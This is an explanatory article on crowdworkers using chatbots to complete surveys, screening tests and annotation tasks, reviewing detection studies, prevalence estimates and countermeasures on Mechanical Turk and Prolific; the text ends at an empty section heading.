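# Crowdworkers using language models to complete screening tests and annotation tasks

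## How online workers are recruited, screened and paid

Crowdwork is paid work that a company or researcher splits into small tasks and offers online to a large pool of people. Crowdworkers answer surveys, label images and texts, transcribe recordings, write short passages and judge the output of AI systems. The buyer pays for a human contribution. A psychologist, for example, wants the worker's own opinion, and an AI developer wants to know which of two answers a person prefers. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, workers have been able to use a chatbot for much of this work, and some do. The buyer usually sees only the completed task and has to guess how the worker produced it.

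### What the platforms sell

Amazon Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005, was the best-known marketplace for online workers for two decades. Buyers, whom Amazon called "requesters", wrote jobs called Human Intelligence Tasks, or HITs, and decided whether to pay for the results. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs* describe a HIT as a self-contained job that a worker can do, submit and collect a reward for. Amazon's documentation put the workforce at more than 500,000 people in 190 countries, but The Next Web noted in *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* that this was not a recent count of active workers. In August 2026 Amazon announced that it would permanently close the marketplace on 30 September. Three newer firms, Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific, now recruit many of the people who do this kind of work for AI developers.

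Prolific began by supplying academics with survey participants and now also serves AI developers. Prolific's *Real human data. Ready in minutes* offers researchers verified people for their studies, and offers AI developers human feedback for training models and testing their safety. In 2026, Prolific's *For gaps that automation can't fix* advertised a pool of more than 300,000 participants in at least 38 countries. The same person may fill in a psychology questionnaire and compare chatbot answers on the same day.

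For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free text from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 58% had used crowdworkers to evaluate model output, 38% to train machine-learning models, 35% for behavioural or cognitive studies and 33% for opinion surveys, and many had done several of these. The most common platforms were Prolific (53%) and Mechanical Turk (47%). The sample leans towards computational linguists, so it probably overstates the share of AI work.

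Preference ratings feed directly into AI systems. A rater, meaning a crowdworker or contractor whose judgments help to train or test a model, reads a prompt and several outputs and says which is better. The developer then trains a second model to predict such choices and adjusts the chatbot so that its outputs score well with that model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) is an early example. The researchers bought comparisons from Scale AI, and gave the firm written instructions and about 100 comparisons that they had made themselves. They found that people often disagree about similar outputs, which often have no clearly right order, and that this makes it hard to check whether a given rater is doing the job properly. This is still a problem, because a requester can mark a bad transcription as wrong but an odd preference may be sincere.

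A single ranking by one rater can also produce many training comparisons. For InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, raters ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt, and the researchers used every pair that the ranking implied, which is 36 pairs for nine outputs. If a worker uses a chatbot to rank nine outputs, all 36 comparisons enter the training data as human feedback.

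### Payment by the task

Mechanical Turk paid workers for each HIT they finished, typically a few cents, regardless of how long it took. Surveys pay more, but they also pay a fixed amount, so faster workers earn more per hour. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, an experiment on chatbot use in online surveys, Xu and Malkin (2026) paid $1.25 for a questionnaire they had designed to take five minutes. A worker who takes the full five minutes earns $15 an hour, and one who finishes in half the time earns $30. Xu and Malkin point out that people who take part in scientific surveys gain only money from them, so some will be content to finish as fast as possible, however poor their answers are.

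The risk of rejection discourages workers from rushing. On Mechanical Turk, requesters had 30 days to approve or reject a submission. The platform did not settle disputes, but workers who thought a rejection unfair could write to the requester and hope for a reply. *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (Kauffman, 2026), written by a former worker and organiser, describes underpaid tasks, mass rejections of completed work and account suspensions caused by faulty algorithms. Workers therefore had reason to be quick but also to avoid looking careless, and these aims conflicted when they had to compose thoughtful paragraphs themselves. A chatbot removes most of this conflict by producing a fluent paragraph in seconds. Speed can still give a worker away, however. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 28 of the 44 researchers who had noticed model-written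 answers named unusually fast completion as a sign.

### The screens before and during a task

Some screening happens before a worker sees any task. Prolific reports in *Product Updates* that each newcomer goes through more than 50 identity and behavioural checks, and that 55% pass. These checks help establish whether a real person opened the account under their own identity, but they are much weaker evidence of what that person does six months later.

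The most common filter after that is the approval rate, the share of a worker's past submissions that requesters accepted. Xu and Malkin admitted only people with a rate above 98%, and on Mechanical Turk they also required at least 100 approved HITs, since a rate based on a few tasks means little. Amazon ran a stricter filter, the Masters Qualification, which it awarded using statistical models of approval rates, time on the platform and variety of work. These records all depend on requesters noticing bad work. Xu and Malkin paid every participant, including those they suspected of using a chatbot, as many ethics boards would want. A worker can therefore use a chatbot for months without damaging their record.

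Requesters who need particular people, such as diabetics or owners of a certain phone, use an eligibility screener, which asks workers a few questions about themselves and admits only those who give the right answers to the paid study. Workers lied on these screeners well before language-model chatbots existed. *Lie for a Dime* (Chandler and Paolacci, 2016) reports four studies on Mechanical Turk in which a substantial number of participants misreported their demographics or the products they owned in order to qualify. As its subtitle states, most of the people who qualified were impostors, even though most answers to the screening questions were honest.

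When a study seeks a rare group, most of the people it admits can be impostors even if most workers answer the screener truthfully. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 workers see a screener and 20 of them own the product in question. All 20 say so, and 5% of the other 980 falsely claim to own it, which adds 49 impostors. About 71% of the people in the study then don't own the product, even though about 95% of the workers told the truth.

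Amazon tried to separate screening questions from the reward by assigning Premium Qualifications based on profile questionnaires that workers had filled in beforehand. But the answers were still self-reported, and Mechanical Turk republished the questionnaires from time to time, so a worker could gain new qualifications by answering differently.

A qualification test asks for a sample of the work instead of a statement about the worker. OpenAI's selection of labellers for InstructGPT is a useful historical case because the researchers wrote down how they did it, in an appendix to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The candidates were contractors whom OpenAI found through Upwork, a freelancing site, or through Scale AI. OpenAI wanted people who would notice sensitive material and handle it well, and it used four criteria:

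- Agreement on flagging. The researchers labelled a set of prompts and outputs for sensitive content (toxic, sexual, violent, political and so on) and compared each candidate's labels with their own.
- Agreement on ranking. Candidates ranked several model outputs by overall quality, and the researchers again compared the results with their own.
- Writing. Candidates wrote replies to a few sensitive prompts that called for nuance. The researchers graded each reply from 1 to 7 and took the average.
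- Self-assessment. Candidates named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. OpenAI wanted a team with broad coverage and could not, for legal reasons, hire by demographic group.

The soft cutoffs were 75% agreement on flagging and on ranking, and 6 out of 7 for the writing. Because nobody can mark the self-assessment right or wrong, the researchers made the final choice by judgment. Three of the four criteria test performance by agreement with OpenAI's own staff, so the procedure favours people who judge as the staff do. None of the four measures honesty or personality.

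Attention checks come in the middle of the task. A typical one tells the respondent to select "disagree" for the third option below, and anyone clicking without reading will probably miss it. These checks are designed to catch inattentive people, but language models process every word, and Xu and Malkin note that they can answer typical checks, arguably better than people can. Researchers still use them. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 61.3% of the researchers who had seen model-written answers and had taken precautions had included attention checks.

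### From ratings to a trait score

A requester who cares about a rater's personality as well as their skill might use a personality test. The usual kind is the self-report inventory, a questionnaire in which people rate how well statements describe them. Most inventories measure the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience. The HEXACO model has six traits. It keeps close equivalents of extraversion, conscientiousness and openness, redefines agreeableness and neuroticism (which it replaces with "emotionality"), and adds honesty-humility.

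Honesty-humility is the trait that matters most for screening raters. According to Lee and Ashton's *Scale Descriptions*, people with very high scores avoid manipulating others for gain and feel little temptation to break rules, while people with very low scores flatter others to get what they want and will break rules for profit. The Big Five capture honesty-humility only in part. In Ashton and Lee's *The HEXACO–60* (2009), it correlated with Big Five agreeableness at .41 among students and .34 among other adults, on a scale where 1 would mean that the two traits ranked people identically.

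The HEXACO–60 is the short form of the inventory. It has 60 statements, ten for each trait, and respondents rate each one from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For honesty-humility, agreement with four of the ten statements points to a high score and agreement with the other six points to a low one. The scorer reverses those six by subtracting the rating from 6, so that a 1 becomes a 5 and a 2 becomes a 4, and then averages all ten. Here is an invented respondent, with the statements in shortened form:

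| Statement | Rating | Scored value |
|---|---|---|
| Would not flatter to get a raise | 4 | 4 |
| Would steal a million if never caught (reversed) | 2 | 4 |
| Having a lot of money is unimportant | 3 | 3 |
| Deserves more respect than the average person (reversed) | 2 | 4 |
| Laughs at bad jokes to get something (reversed) | 4 | 2 |
| Would never take a bribe | 5 | 5 |
| Would enjoy owning luxury goods (reversed) | 4 | 2 |
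| Wants others to see own high status (reversed) | 2 | 4 |
| Would not fake friendship for favours | 4 | 4 |
| Counterfeit money would be tempting (reversed) | 1 | 5 |

The values add up to 37, which gives a score of 3.7. Whether that is high depends on the comparison group, so a firm has to choose one before it sets a pass mark. Our respondent would score almost one standard deviation above the average for male students in Ashton and Lee's Canadian sample (mean 3.04, standard deviation 0.71), but somewhat below the average of 3.98 for women in their sample of Oregon adults.

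There is decent evidence that the score reflects something real, at least when people answer for research and no job depends on it. Ashton and Lee compared 462 students' self-ratings with independent ratings by close acquaintances on the same statements. The two sets of honesty-humility ratings correlated at .54. That is far from perfect agreement, but it would be hard to explain if the students had simply made up their answers.

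The test in the table is easy to fake when a job is at stake, because applicants can tell which answer about bribes looks better without seeing the scoring key. To get a perfect 5.0, an applicant must strongly agree with four statements and strongly disagree with six. Only 0.7% of the Oregon adults had that score. Psychologists use "faking" for answering to obtain a desired score and "social desirability" for the broader tendency to give answers that make one look good. A chatbot can also fill in the ratings.

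Nearly all students finish the short form of the HEXACO-PI-R in 12 minutes or less, but in *HEXACO-PI-R Materials for Researchers*, Lee and Ashton offer it free only for non-profit academic research. A company that wanted to screen raters with it would need their permission.

Integrity tests are closely related to personality tests, and employers use them to predict theft, cheating and rule-breaking at work. Some contain direct questions about attitudes to stealing and past misconduct, and others use personality statements much like those in the table. A personality or integrity test becomes a character screen when someone uses it to decide who may work as a rater.

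### Four uses of a chatbot

Workers can use a chatbot on a task in several ways. They may ask it what a question means, perhaps because the survey is in a second language, and then answer alone. They may write an answer and have the chatbot tidy the grammar or phrasing. They may also paste in the question and submit whatever the chatbot returns. The last two count as AI assistance, because a person still takes part while a model contributes some of the content. An AI agent respondent is a program that operates the browser and completes the whole task without a worker answering.

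A figure for how many workers "use AI" depends heavily on which kinds of use it includes. Xu and Malkin counted anyone who had a model's help in writing at least one open-ended answer. They did not count help with understanding the questions, and they grouped polishing with wholesale generation because a researcher cannot distinguish the two by reading the final text. They found no agents among their 250 participants in July and August 2025, before browser agents were widely available.

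Opinions differ on how much harm polishing does. Xu and Malkin hold that editing help would not affect a study's results. Velutharambath and colleagues cite research in which even light editing by a model altered the meaning and voice of a text. The second view seems safer for any study of how people express themselves, but polishing probably matters little in a survey that only records whether someone objects to drones overhead.

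Much crowdwork involves no prose, though. A bounded response is an answer from a fixed set, such as a rating, a label or a number. With no wording to polish, a chatbot can only explain the question or supply the answer, and a 4 from a chatbot looks the same as a 4 from a person. Preference ratings are bounded responses, as are all sixty answers on the HEXACO–60.

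## The 2023 summarisation experiments on Mechanical Turk and Prolific

The debate about chatbot use in crowdwork began in June 2023, when Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that Mechanical Turk workers had used a language model for 33–46% of the summaries they submitted in a small writing task. The title plays on Mechanical Turk's old nickname, "artificial artificial intelligence", given because people did work that looked automatic to the requester. A month later the same three researchers, from the Swiss university EPFL, ran a larger version of the experiment on Prolific with two colleagues from Prolific and one from Microsoft Research.

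### A task that suits a chatbot

Both studies reused an experiment that Ribeiro and West published with a colleague in 2019, on how information gets lost as people pass a message along. In that experiment, workers shortened abstracts of medical papers from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, other workers shortened those summaries, and so on for several rounds. There were 16 abstracts, four each on vaccination, breast cancer, cardiovascular disease and nutrition. In 2023 the researchers kept only one round, in which a worker read one abstract and summarised it in at least 100 words.

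The researchers chose this task partly because it is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot. It also required human text, since the aim was to learn how people lose information when they summarise. The 2019 summaries predated ChatGPT, so the researchers also had text that was certainly written by people.

The task also encourages chatbot use because it asks for no opinion or personal experience, and a worker can paste the instructions and the abstract into a chatbot unchanged. The Mechanical Turk workers earned a fixed $1 per summary, which the researchers expected to take about four minutes, so finishing faster raised their hourly pay. When the researchers measured how common AI use was, their instructions did not mention AI, so the workers who used it were not breaking any rule of the task.

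### 46 summaries on Mechanical Turk

Around 1 June 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues collected 48 summaries from 44 workers, leaving 46 after they removed duplicates. They then needed to tell which ones a model had written, but commercial detectors did badly on this kind of text. GPTZero, one of the best known, recognised only six of ten summaries that the researchers had made with ChatGPT.

The researchers built their own classifier by training a small existing language model on examples from this one task. The human-written examples were the 16 original abstracts and 128 summaries from 2019. For the model-written examples, they gave ChatGPT the Mechanical Turk instructions and had it write 20 summaries of each abstract, 320 in all. They suspected many workers had also given ChatGPT the instructions, because the keystroke logs showed workers copying them.

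The classifier was right 99% of the time on examples held back from training. It was right 97% of the time in a harder test that held back every text about four of the abstracts. The harder test matters more because it suggests that the classifier had learned something about how ChatGPT writes summaries in general, and had not just memorised its wording for particular papers.

The classifier gives each summary a probability of being model-written and flags those above a chosen cutoff. With a cutoff of 50%, it flagged 21 of the 46 summaries, or 46% (95% confidence interval 31–61%). With a cutoff of 98%, it flagged 15, or 33% (20–45%). The widely cited range of 33–46% comes from these two cutoffs and leaves out the uncertainty from having only 46 summaries. Taken together, the two confidence intervals run from 20% to 61%.

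Since nearly every worker wrote just one summary, the rate per submission and the rate per worker are almost the same. In June 2023 Futurism quoted Ribeiro's announcement that 33–46% of crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk had used language models "in a text production task". That description is fair as long as the figure is applied only to text production.

The task page also recorded what workers typed, copied and pasted. The classifier did not use these records, so they provide a partly independent check on its results. Five workers' summaries involved no pasting, and the classifier labelled all five as human at the stricter cutoff. The researchers read this as a sign that it rarely mislabels human writing. But five is a very small sample, and a classifier that wrongly flagged one human text in five would still label all five correctly about a third of the time.

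Workers pasted text into the other 41 summaries, but many had pasted passages from the abstract and rearranged them, so pasting alone proves little. The researchers therefore measured the longest unbroken stretch of text that each summary shared with its abstract. In 13 of the pasted summaries, this stretch was less than a tenth of the abstract's length, and the classifier had flagged 10 of those 13. The most likely source of the pasted text in these 13 is a chatbot, although a few workers may have written in a word processor first. This is better evidence than the five typed summaries, but the sample was very small, and the paper was still a preprint labelled work in progress.

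### Three estimates from Prolific

On 3 July 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues gave the same task to 168 Prolific workers, paying £9 an hour (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023). They trained a new classifier on a larger set of 724 human summaries from 2019 and 1,440 summaries by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. In validation, more than 99% of the texts it flagged were model-written, and it caught more than 96.5% of the model-written texts.

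The researchers turned its output into a prevalence in three ways:

| Method | How it works | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify and count | Count every summary with a probability above 50% | 33.3% | 25.9–40.1% |
| Probabilistic count | Adjust the probabilities to match the classifier's actual accuracy, then average them | 35.2% | 29.8–40.6% |
| Corrected count | Count as in the first row, then correct for the classifier's known error rates | 35.4% | 27.8–43.0% |

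The probabilistic count avoids a hard cutoff. A summary with a 60% probability of being model-written adds 0.6 to the total instead of 1, so doubtful cases count for less. This works only if about 60% of the texts scored at 60% are in fact model-written. The reported calibration error, which measures how far the probabilities miss this target, was 0.782 even after adjustment. That is very high on the usual scale from 0 to 1, and hard to reconcile with a classifier that was nearly always right in testing. It may be a reporting error, but it is a reason to put less weight on this estimate.

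The three figures agree closely, but they all come from the same classifier, so an error in it would affect all three. As a check, the researchers ran GPTZero on the same summaries, and it flagged 28.5% of them, a lower but similar share.

The paper appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in February 2025. This version gives the sample as 161 in the main text and 168 in the methods. The larger number fits the results better, because 56 out of 168 summaries is 33.3% and no whole number out of 161 gives that percentage.

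The best support for the estimate of language model use comes from data on workers' copying and pasting. About 53% of the Prolific workers had copied text, compared with 89% on Mechanical Turk. The classifier flagged 55% of the summaries where workers had copied text and only 9% of those where they hadn't. If it were detecting only formal writing, for example, there would be no obvious reason for such a large difference between the two groups.

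However, the 9% has two possible explanations. Some workers may have read a chatbot's answer on a phone and typed it in by hand, in which case the classifier was right about them. Or the classifier may have wrongly flagged people who wrote unusually smooth summaries of their own. The estimate depends on which explanation is correct.

### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

A classifier makes two kinds of mistake, and they push the count in opposite directions. Call the share of model-written texts that it flags the true positive rate (TPR), and the share of human texts that it flags the false positive rate (FPR). If *p* is the true share of model-written summaries, the flagged ones consist of model-written texts that it caught and human texts that it wrongly accused:

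share flagged = *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR

Multiplying out the second term and collecting everything with *p* in it gives:

share flagged − FPR = *p* × (TPR − FPR)

Dividing both sides by the bracket gives the correction:

*p* = (share flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests for disease, and machine-learning researchers call it the adjusted count. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives the same derivation.

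For example, the classifier flagged 56 of 168 summaries, a share of 0.3333. If it detects 96.5% of model-written texts, the lowest rate in the Prolific validation, and wrongly flags 1% of human texts, then *p* = (0.3333 − 0.01) / (0.965 − 0.01) = 0.3233 / 0.955 = 33.9%. That means about 57 workers used a model. The classifier flagged 55 of them, missed two and wrongly flagged one of the 111 others, for a total of 56. The researchers' own correction gave a slightly higher figure, 35.4%, because they used error rates estimated from their training data.

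The correction divides the sampling error by TPR − FPR as well, which widens the margin of error. The increase is small with a good classifier. If a classifier flags human and model texts equally often, TPR − FPR is zero and the flags carry no information.

The adjusted count depends on the classifier's error rates from testing still holding for the new texts. *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* (2021) states this assumption, and Edwards and colleagues think the lack of suitable error rates may be the largest barrier to using the method. There are good reasons to doubt the assumption here. The classifier was trained on unedited GPT output produced with two prompts, but workers could edit the text, write other prompts or use a different chatbot. Its human examples were four years old and came from Mechanical Turk, while the new workers were on Prolific.

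The same 56 flags give quite different answers under different error rates:

| True positive rate | False positive rate | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 96.5% | 1% | 33.9% |
| 96.5% | 9% | 27.8% |
| 70% | 1% | 46.9% |

In the middle row, every flagged summary from the workers who hadn't copied text counts as a false positive. The last row is based on the assumption that 30% of the model-written summaries went undetected because of editing and unfamiliar chatbots, an invented but plausible figure. The problem remains in every row, and the Prolific result suggests that between a quarter and a half of the workers used a model.

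False positives matter far more when chatbot use is rare. Suppose only 1% of workers use a model, and the classifier flags 96.5% of their texts and 5% of everyone else's. It will flag 5.9% of all submissions, and about five out of six flags will be wrong. Edwards and colleagues give a medical example. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The correction cut this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Much of that uncertainty came from the validation data, which included only 32 uninfected people, one of whom had tested positive. If the flagged share is lower than the false positive rate, the formula gives a negative prevalence, a sign that the assumed error rates can't be right for that sample.

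### Asking workers not to, and making it harder

On 23 July 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues split another 720 Prolific workers, paid £10 an hour, among nine versions of the task. The versions combined three sets of instructions with three levels of difficulty.

Some workers got no request about AI, only a notice that the researchers expected high-quality summaries and would inspect some of them. Others got an indirect request for the best human-generated responses and a summary in their own words. Workers who got the direct request were told not to use ChatGPT or other AI models and warned that the researchers would be monitoring for it.

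The obstacles worked on copying. In one version the abstract appeared as an image, so that workers couldn't select the text, and in another the page disabled copying and pasting altogether. The probabilistic count gave these estimates of the share of summaries written with a model:

| | No obstacle | Abstract as image | Copy and paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
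| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

The strictest versions brought the rate down from 27.6% to just under 16%. The researchers describe this as a reduction of about half, from around 30%, but the table's figures put it closer to 42%. On average across the table, the direct request lowered the rate by about 6 percentage points and each of the obstacles by 7 or 8. The indirect request, which asked people to use their own words, lowered it by only 2 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.38).

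Each condition had about 80 workers, so the individual estimates are noisy. The version with no request and no obstacle was nearly the same as the task run three weeks earlier, but the same counting method gave 27.6% for this version and 35.2% for the earlier task. The confidence intervals overlap, so chance could explain the gap, but the gap is two-thirds as large as the reduction the strictest measures achieved.

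Classifier errors could make the measured fall too small or too large. If the classifier wrongly flagged a few human summaries in every version, the strict measures worked better than the percentages suggest. But workers who had to retype a chatbot's answer may have reworded it, and if the classifier missed some of those summaries as a result, the measures worked less well than the percentages suggest.

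One of the researchers' two other measures of chatbot use was a pair of signs that should rarely flag anyone wrongly but miss most cases. ChatGPT's website added four blank lines to the end of an answer when users copied it in a certain way, and some workers pasted those in. Others finished faster than a person could have read the abstract at 400 words a minute and typed the summary at 80. By these signs, use fell from 10.9% with no restrictions to zero with the direct request and pasting disabled. But part of that fall would have happened even if chatbot use hadn't changed, because disabling pasting also kept out the blank lines. Obstacles to chatbot use generally remove some of the evidence that a researcher would use to catch the remaining users.

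The other measure was a question after the task about whether workers had used AI tools, with a promise that they would still be paid and that their accounts wouldn't suffer. With no obstacle in place, the direct request cut admissions from 15.8% to 3.0%, while the classifier's estimate fell only from 27.6% to 24.0%. The numbers are small, but the request seems to have done more to stop workers admitting to chatbot use than to stop the use itself. Of the 31 workers identified by the telltale signs, only 11 admitted using AI. Another 31 admitted it although neither the signs nor the classifier had identified them, so each of the three measures missed some users.

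Researchers have since adopted these measures widely. Among those in the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues who had seen model-written answers and had taken precautions, 67.7% had warned workers about AI and 32.3% had disabled copying and pasting. Velutharambath and colleagues worry that a warning may give workers the idea of using AI. The Prolific experiment showed no sign of this for the direct request, which lowered the estimates in every column. The obstacles to copying have probably lost more of their effect since then. Within months of the experiment, as Veselovsky and colleagues noted, chatbots could read images and browser tools could send selected text to a model without any copying.

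### Good summaries that resemble each other

The model-written summaries were good. To measure quality, the researchers had marked key terms in each abstract, such as those describing the medical study's participants, treatments and outcomes. Summaries that the classifier flagged as model-written kept 40.1% of these terms, compared with 31.2% for the rest. The measure is probably biased towards the human summaries, because copying phrases from the abstract raises the score and people copied longer stretches.

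The direct request not to use AI also had a drawback. Workers who received it kept about 6 percentage points fewer key terms, even in summaries that the classifier labelled as human. The published version suggests that these workers also became wary of borrowing phrases from the abstract, perhaps because copied phrases might look suspicious. A requester who only wants accurate summaries might reasonably leave the request out.

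The flagged summaries were also much more alike. For each pair of summaries of the same abstract, the researchers looked for the longest sequence of words that appeared in both in the same order, even if other words came between them. The resulting similarity score averaged 45.6% among flagged summaries and 27.1% among the others.

This comparison is partly circular. The classifier flags summaries that resemble ChatGPT's writing, so the flagged summaries are bound to resemble each other to some extent. The finding on key terms is more reliable, since the researchers saw a similar difference when they sorted the summaries by workers' admissions or by the telltale signs. There is also separate evidence of similarity from the Mechanical Turk study, where the classifier could recognise ChatGPT's summaries of papers that were not in its training data. This would be difficult if ChatGPT wrote in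 many different ways.

Similarity between the summaries hardly matters for a website that needs plain-language versions of medical papers. But it would have ruined the 2019 experiment, as it would a survey of opinions, because the chatbot's habits would have replaced the differences between people that the researchers wanted to study. Standard quality checks won't help much, since these summaries would pass most of them.

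### How far the results reach

The two studies are good evidence that many online workers in mid-2023 used a chatbot for a long, impersonal writing task when nobody had asked them not to. They provide little evidence about chatbot use for ratings, labels or multiple-choice questions. Reading and summarising a medical abstract takes several minutes, so a chatbot saves a lot of time. Choosing a number from 1 to 5 takes seconds, and pasting the question into a chatbot could easily take longer.

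Veselovsky and colleagues still argue in the published version that their findings apply broadly to crowdwork. They reason that models can do a growing range of tasks, that workers earn more by finishing faster, and that many workers are already skilled at using software to speed up their work. These are sensible reasons to expect chatbot use to spread, but the experiments did not test any of them on tasks other than summarisation.

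The figures are also specific to 2023. Workers who said they often used ChatGPT in daily life were 18.7 percentage points more likely to use it for the summary, so other things being equal, the rate should rise as more people use chatbots regularly. Age had a much smaller effect, with the likelihood of use falling by less than 2 points per decade of age.

Later papers have tended to omit these limitations. Velutharambath and colleagues, for instance, cite the Prolific work as an estimate that 30–40% of crowdworkers rely on language models "for text production", without mentioning the medical abstracts or that the workers were free to use AI. They cite it alongside a later finding that 34% of Prolific participants reported using a model for open-ended survey questions. The two numbers are close, but they come from different tasks and methods. A study of workers' own ChatGPT histories found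 a rate of only about 1% across all tasks.

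## Surveys checked by keystrokes and self-reports

The classifiers in the 2023 experiments worked on summaries of at least 100 words. Answers to open survey questions are much shorter, and *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) notes that existing detectors suit long texts better than short fragments spread over several text boxes. Xu and Malkin therefore looked mainly at how participants entered their answers. Their survey page recorded keystrokes, copying and pasting, mouse clicks and switches to other browser tabs. The consent form disclosed the recording, which may have deterred some chatbot users.

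### Five versions of a survey about drones

The survey asked people how they would feel if a delivery drone filmed them in public or through a bedroom window, and what the operator should do with the footage. Like many privacy surveys, it mixed multiple-choice and open questions. Xu and Malkin ran it in five versions, all with participants in the United States:

| Version | Platform | Participants | Flagged for chatbot use |
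|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Prolific | 50 | 8% |
| 10 minutes | Prolific | 50 | 2% |
| 5 minutes, with a request not to use AI | Prolific | 50 | 0% |
| 5 minutes | Mechanical Turk | 49 | 83.7% |
| 5 minutes, copying and pasting disabled | Mechanical Turk | 51 | At least 27.5%, by a different method |

In the first four versions, a participant counted as a suspected chatbot user if any of these applied:

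- Copying and pasting. The participant copied text out of the survey and also pasted in text from elsewhere. Snippets of fewer than ten words did not count.
- Repeated pasting. The participant pasted at least once per open question, with the threshold set at three. This catches people who show the chatbot a screenshot and so never copy the question.
- Leftover words. The pasted text contained a phrase from a chatbot's website. One participant pasted in the words "Ask ChatGPT", which appear on a button when a user selects part of an answer, and deleted them before submitting.
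- Admission. The participant answered yes when the survey asked at the end whether they had used AI to fill it in.

A single copy or paste is weak evidence of chatbot use, since 30.7% of participants copied or pasted at least once. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, found that up to 45% of participants copied or pasted text, which Xu and Malkin treat as an upper bound on chatbot use. Xu and Malkin's own copy-and-paste rule does not flag people who run their own answers through a grammar checker, because they never copy the survey's text. It also does not flag people who quote the survey back to the researcher.

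The criteria can still flag people who didn't use a chatbot and miss people who did. Someone who drafts every answer in a word processor looks like a chatbot user. Someone who takes a screenshot and pastes only one or two answers gets through, as does anyone who retypes a chatbot's answer. Xu and Malkin doubt that people retype answers, because it would save no time. That reasoning seems hasty, since retyping still saves the effort of thinking of something to say, and the people they flagged took longer on the survey than everyone else.

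The bigger weakness is that nobody knows which participants used a chatbot. Xu and Malkin read all the responses and logs, wrote criteria that captured the ones they found suspicious, and then applied the criteria to the same responses. They had tried to get known cases in a pilot by randomly assigning 88 students to use a chatbot or not. But the students, who sat in a room with the researchers, behaved unlike online workers. For example, they didn't browse other websites during the survey, and some pasted in several paragraphs without shortening them.

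### The gap between the platforms

The percentages are rough because each version had only about 50 people. The 8% on Prolific is four people, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 19%. The interval for Mechanical Turk is about 70% to 93%. Chance still can't explain a gap this large between two groups that answered the same survey under the same entry requirements.

The Mechanical Turk figure may not describe 49 separate people. Of those participants, 40.8% had internet addresses closely related to another participant's, while none of the Prolific participants did. Xu and Malkin think this may indicate coordinated participation. A few people running many accounts would raise the rate per submission, and we could infer little from it about the ordinary worker.

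Where participants come from also matters outside these two platforms. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a preprint whose researchers checked about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies and found that fewer than 1% contained text that a person probably hadn't written. Among 400 responses from a thirteenth company, the figure was around 16%. Prolific built the detector and paid for the study, so it had a commercial interest in the result. But the pattern of one bad supplier among many good ones fits what Xu and Malkin saw, and an average rate for "online surveys" would hide this difference between suppliers.

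In the ordinary Mechanical Turk version, 19 of the 49 participants said they had used AI, but the pasting criteria had already flagged 17 of them. Without the admissions, the rate of suspected AI use would fall only from 83.7% to about 80%. The other 22 people flagged on Mechanical Turk denied using AI. On Prolific, all 150 participants denied it, including the five who were suspected, although they had been told that their answer would not affect their pay.

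Xu and Malkin argue that an admission of using AI is useful even when it is false, because the person making it is then either lying or not reading. That is a good reason to discard the response, but a weaker reason to count the person as a chatbot user.

### A polite request, a longer survey and a paste ban

One group on Prolific first saw a page explaining that the study needed real people's real opinions, in their own words. The page asked them not to use AI tools, and they could either agree or say that they could not guarantee it. The criteria flagged nobody in this group, compared with four people in the ordinary version.

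This is weak evidence that the request worked. With 50 people per group, a fall from four flagged participants to none is not statistically significant. The ordinary version would have needed six, even without correcting for the paper's many other comparisons. With no cases among 50 people, the true rate could still be as high as 7%. The larger 2023 Prolific experiment is better evidence on requests, and the effect there was modest. Still, the request takes almost no effort, and Xu and Malkin recommend it partly because honest participants learn from it what the researcher expects.

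They had expected the 10-minute survey to attract more chatbot use because it had three more open questions and people get tired. The criteria flagged one person instead of four, a difference that could again easily be due to chance. It is still unknown whether a much longer survey would tempt people to use chatbots.

On Mechanical Turk, Xu and Malkin also tried disabling copying and pasting. This made their main criteria useless, so they judged each response separately. They estimate that at least 27.5% of participants may have used a chatbot, and 31.4% said they had. The 27.5% estimate does not show a fall from 83.7%, because the two figures come from different methods and the lower one is a minimum.

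Participants gave poor answers in 29.4% of the responses, writing "yes" or "no" to questions that asked for an explanation, or something unrelated, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy. Keystroke records were missing for 13.7% of the responses, which never happened in the other versions. Those participants may have switched off the script that blocked pasting, which would also have stopped the recording. One answer to a question about an ideal dinner guest was 72 words long and chose the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace.

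Xu and Malkin conclude that researchers should keep allowing people to paste. They give no comparable count of poor answers for the version that allowed pasting, so it is hard to say how much damage the ban did. Still, it is plausible, as they argue, that someone who was never going to write a thoughtful answer will write a bad one if using the chatbot becomes inconvenient, so chatbot use falls but the data don't improve. Xu and Malkin suspect a ban would do less harm on a platform with more conscientious workers.

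### How the flagged answers differed

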